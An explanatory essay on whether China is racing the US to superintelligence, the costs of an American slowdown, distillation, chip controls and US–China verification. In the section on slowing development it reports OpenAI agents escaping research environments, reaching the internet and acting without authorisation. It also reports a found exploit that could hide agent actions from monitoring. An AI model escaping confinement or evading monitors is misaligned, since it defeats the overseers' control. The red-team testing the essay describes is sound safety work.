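China wants to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and US intelligence agencies think it aims to displace the United States. That doesn't necessarily mean China is racing to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" created largely in the US. An account in Transformer, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, bases the argument on what Chinese officials have written and done.

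The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to put AI to work across the economy, partly because the population is ageing. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all technologies whose benefits came from wide use. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people.

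The Chinese government's actions may be better evidence of whether it is racing than its documents. Transformer finds no concerted government effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. After Washington approved sales of the H200 chip, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect domestic chipmakers. A government might turn away the best chips on offer if it expected a contest lasting decades and feared depending on its rival, but it would be unlikely to do so if it believed the next two years would decide the outcome.

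Some evidence suggests that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and their companies have gone to great lengths to obtain American chips. China's top leaders call for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, though they also call for controls on the risks. State media celebrate whenever the gap with the United States narrows. The editors who introduced Huxiu's translation of the CNAS report describe a rivalry, though perhaps not a race to superintelligence. They present Chinese models as one of several technologies breaking an American monopoly over the world's infrastructure, and regard the report as lobbying to suppress China.

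Some Chinese officials sound as worried about AI as American ones, and recent Chinese statements don't suggest that the country thinks it is about to win. The Associated Press reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system, and named Claude and GPT as tools that could help attackers find weaknesses in software. Beijing also denied American accusations of illicit distillation and accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

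On balance, China is competing hard to have strong AI, to use it widely and to stop depending on the United States. The public evidence does not show a state project to reach superintelligence first. This is a judgement about policy in 2026, which could change quickly if frontier models began to look decisive. Even without such a project, Chinese companies would keep following the frontier for commercial reasons, so the gap could still close.

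### Who gains from the idea of a race

According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of requests such as looser copyright rules on training data.

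Companies that say China is close behind in AI draw opposite conclusions about selling it chips. Anthropic sees China's closeness as a reason for tighter controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips so that its developers stay with American technology. David Sacks, who had pushed to relax restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales as the White House's AI adviser, said in June that the American lead was only six to nine months. Since people who agree that the lead is small disagree about chip sales, their positions must depend largely on their interests or other beliefs.

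Critics of the race narrative have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded research groups that shaped American chip controls and has close links with Anthropic. These ties do not undermine Transformer's evidence, which is mostly public statements and advertisements.

Describing AI as a race can still change what China does. The White House published its Action Plan during an AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, heard a Chinese participant there say that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

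## Whether slower development would be safer or would lose the lead

The first argument for slowing AI development is that developers do not yet reliably control what they build. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September another OpenAI model reached the internet from a research environment meant to confine it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

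None of this was a catastrophe, but a later escape could do irreversible harm if developers keep releasing stronger models before anyone has understood the last one. Models become more capable every few months, and controlling them often takes longer. Researchers have to find out why a model misbehaved, outside testers need time with each new system, and a legislature may take years to pass a law. Amodei argued in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and he wanted permanent evaluators embedded in the companies. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's rivals, agreed with the sentiment.

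There is some evidence that even a little extra time helps. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. However, in an earlier review, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring.

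Opponents of a slowdown can cite the same episode, because finding the flaws took capable AI agents. OpenAI could perhaps have run the tests without stopping its training. Still, it had trained powerful models in those environments for some time, and the flaws were discovered only after one of them had escaped.

### What would slow down

People who call for slower AI development have quite different policies in mind.

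| Policy | What it slows | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses training | That company's next models | Every other company's work |
| One country limits compute | Large training runs and experiments there | Work abroad and the search for better algorithms |
| One country limits automated research | The use of AI to improve AI | Research by people, with the same chips |
| Companies delay releases | Public use, and copying by rivals | Training and use inside the companies |
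| The United States and China agree on limits | Frontier development in both countries | Hidden projects and work in other countries |
| A ban on superintelligence | Work beyond an agreed level of capability | Use of existing AI and work below that level |

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capability, for example by limiting compute or automated research. Delaying a release is not pacing, because a company can keep improving a model it has not released. A delay also would not have prevented the July or September incidents, which happened during OpenAI's own testing and training.

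A pause by one company is the easiest slowdown to arrange but probably achieves the least. In Gan's model of competing companies, a rule that applied to all of them cut the chance of catastrophe far more than one company slowing down. A ban on superintelligence would be the strongest measure, but governments would have to agree on a threshold before anyone knew which systems were close to it.

### The pauses of 2026

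In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training runs then resumed, but the largest planned one stayed on hold. A second OpenAI pause, of 11 days, ended on 1 October. Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer.

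OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, or about an eighth of a six-and-a-half-month lead. The company probably lost less time than that, because other research and product work continued during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The United States as a whole lost even less, since other American companies could keep training.

A delay of a few weeks is too small to show up in the published comparisons, since Epoch AI has measured gaps of four to 14 months. If anything, the American lead seemed to be growing by late November, which Tom's Hardware attributes to American restrictions on China. The pauses are good evidence that one company can stop for a few weeks without losing the lead to China, but they provide very little evidence about the effects of a year-long national slowdown.

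The safeguards that OpenAI added may slow its work more than the pauses did. Its staff are expected to stop an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the monitoring system's warning about it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it monitors.

### How much China depends on American AI

Whether a long slowdown would lose the lead depends largely on what Chinese developers would do without new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk examined this question in December 2026, using estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

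The leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is about half that. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months through distillation.

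A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of compute corresponds to about 3.25 months. Distillation recovers 6.5 months, as much as two doublings, or four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes the same comparison.

The claim that copying accounts for half of the gap depends heavily on IFP's estimate of the compute ratio. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which uses spending figures for 2025, puts the American advantage in compute at only about five times. By IFP's rule, that would be worth about 7.5 months, which is close to the lead that Epoch AI measures, leaving little for distillation to explain. IFP compares the leading AI companies, while the AI Futures Project starts from all spending on AI chips, so IFP's ratio is more relevant to who builds the best model.

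There is little direct evidence on distillation. IFP checked its estimate against results such as DeepSeek's own experiments, and ChinaTalk considers such results useful but scarce. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a study in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after researchers trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. That gain is large, but the small model was weak and its teacher was much stronger. A Chinese model only half a year behind its American teacher might gain less.

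Chinese companies also benefit from following American ones in other ways. American companies pay high prices for new training data and tasks, and Chinese ones can buy much of the same material months later for far less. Sometimes a follower only needs to know that an idea works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. For these reasons, ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from American progress.

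Chinese developers might instead be closing the gap by using their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk argues against this explanation because companies with more compute can run more experiments, and because American companies also learn from Chinese discoveries. If ChinaTalk is wrong, China gained part of the 6.5 months through its own work and would keep that gain during an American slowdown.

### What a slowdown would cost

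The table shows how many months China would take to overtake the United States if American developers slowed down while Chinese developers continued at today's pace. One column is for the case where China would be 6.5 months behind if it could not copy anything, and the other uses IFP's estimate of 13 months.

| American pace | China 6.5 months behind on its own | China 13 months behind on its own |
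|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of today's | 26 | 52 |
| Half of today's | 13 | 26 |
| Complete halt | 6.5 | 13 |

If IFP is right, the United States could develop AI at half speed for about two years before China overtook it. During that time Chinese developers might keep their models close behind by copying American ones, but they could not pull ahead until China's own research had caught up. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

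The comparison does not hold if China can build on what it copies. A Chinese company that had matched an American model whose development had stalled could use its own new model to write code, plan experiments and train a successor. Its research would then speed up, so China might overtake the United States somewhere between the two columns. This matters most for a complete halt, because China could copy everything the American companies had made and then build on it.

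Limits on compute would shorten the United States' lead by less than one might expect. If American companies gave up half of their compute, their advantage would fall from sixteenfold to eightfold, and by IFP's rule the lead without distillation would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If they gave up three-quarters, it would fall to 6.5 months. Distillation would shorten the lead further. After giving up three-quarters of its compute, the United States would still be about three months ahead if distillation always closed half of the gap, but would have no lead if it always recovered 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

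This rule comes from years in which people did most of the research. If AI systems start to improve their successors quickly, a country that limits automated research on its own could fall behind much faster than the table suggests. Such limits are riskiest in this scenario, which also gives people the most reason to want them.

Delaying releases can instead lengthen the American lead, because Chinese developers can't copy a model before it is released. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The true lead, counted from when the model was finished, is nine months, and the lead visible to customers, counted from its release, is seven. If the American company held the model back until September, Chinese developers working alone would match it after about 13 months, in February of the next year. The true lead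 would grow to 13 months, although the visible lead would shrink to five.

ChinaTalk also expects release delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it. The American companies would lose some sales, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. But the example assumes that news of the model does not leak. Chinese researchers could start before September if they learned how the model worked from a former employee or a research paper.

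### Whether China could carry on without American help

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are harvesting outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, and they may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. At OpenAI, testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now do so in less than 1 per cent.

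Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but they can't hide the finished work from the customers who receive it. A programmer who uses Claude can see the code it writes and most of the steps it takes, and a Chinese developer can run that code to check whether it works before training on it. Programming is also the most useful skill for automating AI research.

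Chinese firms, universities and officials have come to rely on distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use with Beijing's encouragement, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. When American officials complained in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

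If the defences worked completely, the American lead should grow to about 13 months. But an American slowdown would then not slow China, because China would already be working independently. China would overtake on the same date in both cases. Supporters of pacing can therefore count on either a longer lead or China slowing down too, but not both.

Access to American chips also matters. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, to run AI. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million in chips, some under a made-up brand name. The largest channel is renting chips in foreign data centres. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

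Enforcing export controls can reduce China's access to advanced chips. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has since delayed its releases because it has fewer chips, while data centres in the region have idle capacity. These are early reports, and Chinese companies have found ways around previous rules.

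Over a longer period, China could become less dependent. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is catching up but remains behind. For example, Huawei's network for linking its chips carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's. China also cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, so only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese memory. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese AI companies are short of capital as well as compute.

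Copying may be holding China back. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly did so partly to avoid angering Washington and partly because he thought copying could at best narrow the gap and would make it hard to overtake. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. If an American slowdown or better defences left Chinese companies with nothing new to copy, some might do the original research they now postpone. That would probably weaken them for a year or two but could make them stronger later.

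These estimates support a temporary slowdown better than an indefinite one. China's dependence gives the United States some time, but the longer a slowdown lasts, the more of its own chips and methods China can develop.

### The lead as a budget for safety

In his essay, Amodei argues that the United States should not slow down by more than its lead over China. If democracies slow down by more than that, he warns, Chinese projects that have not slowed down "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first, which fits Anthropic's goal of a 12- to 24-month lead. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has a similar plan to build a lead and then use it to work on safety.

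This plan is a coherent answer to people who see only a choice between racing and surrender. But a longer American lead may frighten China into sabotage or an attack before the United States has used any of that lead for safety. The American government has also adopted only the first of the plan's two parts so far, tightening chip controls but refusing to slow AI development.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that it was fine if companies wanted to slow down, but that Congress should not make them. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump called the dire warnings about AI exaggerated. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not let international regulation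 control or stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The columnist Marc Thiessen and the defence-technology executive Christian Brose also reject a slowdown.

Johnson's objection is strongest against a long halt imposed on every American company while China carries on, and much weaker against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten lists the usual proposals, under which companies would publish safety policies and descriptions of how their models should behave, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. The blog describes these as relatively cheap. Even OpenAI's more demanding monitoring would be affordable, since IFP's rule implies a delay of less than a month if it added 20 per cent to a company's total computing costs.

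A separate objection is that a pause makes later development more dangerous. Suppose governments stop large training runs for a year but companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms. When the pause ends, a company could train a far more capable model in one step. Safety researchers would have spent the extra year studying weaker systems, and the new model might behave in ways they had not seen.

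How serious this is depends on how the pause is designed. A limit on the total number of chips would let less computing power build up during the pause than a limit on training alone. Governments could also raise the limit in stages, with tests at each stage. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it resumed smaller runs before its largest one. A rule that ended on a fixed date, regardless of what researchers had learned by then, would be the most likely to cause a sudden jump.

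### Whether any lead would be large enough

Qian asked in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian doubts that Americans will ever feel far enough ahead to slow down, and thinks fear of losing to China is more of an obstacle than the measured gap. Unless people address that fear, Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation.

The budget plan does not specify when the spending starts, so officials could keep postponing it. A six-month lead seems too small to risk. A government that thought AI might soon become decisive would value a 12-month lead even more, so it might be no more willing to give up any of it. Each new American model would also give officials a reason to wait for the next one.

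Supporters could answer by committing in advance to slow down. The US government might announce, for example, that once an independent index showed a 12-month lead, American companies would spend six of those months on testing and safety research. The commitment would be easy to cancel, but its opponents would at least have to explain what had changed. Without specific numbers like these, nobody could tell whether supporters ever planned to slow down.

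The fear that Qian describes has some rational basis. The measured gap covers only models that outsiders can test, and a government that fears permanent defeat will care about even a small chance of being wrong. That is a reason to want better information about Chinese AI, but a larger lead would not be enough, since the same doubt would remain whether the lead was 12 months or 24.

### The US-China dialogue and the problem of checking

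If China slowed down too, the United States could slow down without giving up its lead. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

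After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. He insisted that competition between the countries would not affect this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that he still wanted American companies to keep their lead. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

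None of these reported agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. A channel for discussing incidents might still prevent a misunderstanding, and officials who meet regularly can discuss harder subjects later. But the United States is also restricting China's ability to build AI, and China objected to the new American chip rules only days before the Shenzhen meeting.

An agreement to slow down would need a way for each side to check that the other was complying. How hard this is depends on what the agreement limits. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, so inspectors could count their chips and compare the totals with sales records. Release dates are public, but inspectors could not use them to detect models that a company uses only internally. A limit on automated research would be hardest to check, because the same chips and software can run an AI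 researcher or a customer's programming assistant.

OpenAI's experience suggests how difficult inspection would be. The company let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal systems, and they found flaws in the monitoring meant to record what its agents did. OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Inspectors from a rival country would get less access from a less willing host, and both governments would worry that inspections were a cover for stealing model weights.

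Chip controls also affect verification. When Chinese companies rent American chips in Malaysia or Norway, the owners of the data centres can record how much compute each customer uses, and a foreign government could ask for those records. Smuggled chips leave no such records. If American restrictions push Chinese developers towards smuggled chips or Huawei chips in data centres at home, they may widen the American lead while making it harder to check whether China is keeping to an agreement.
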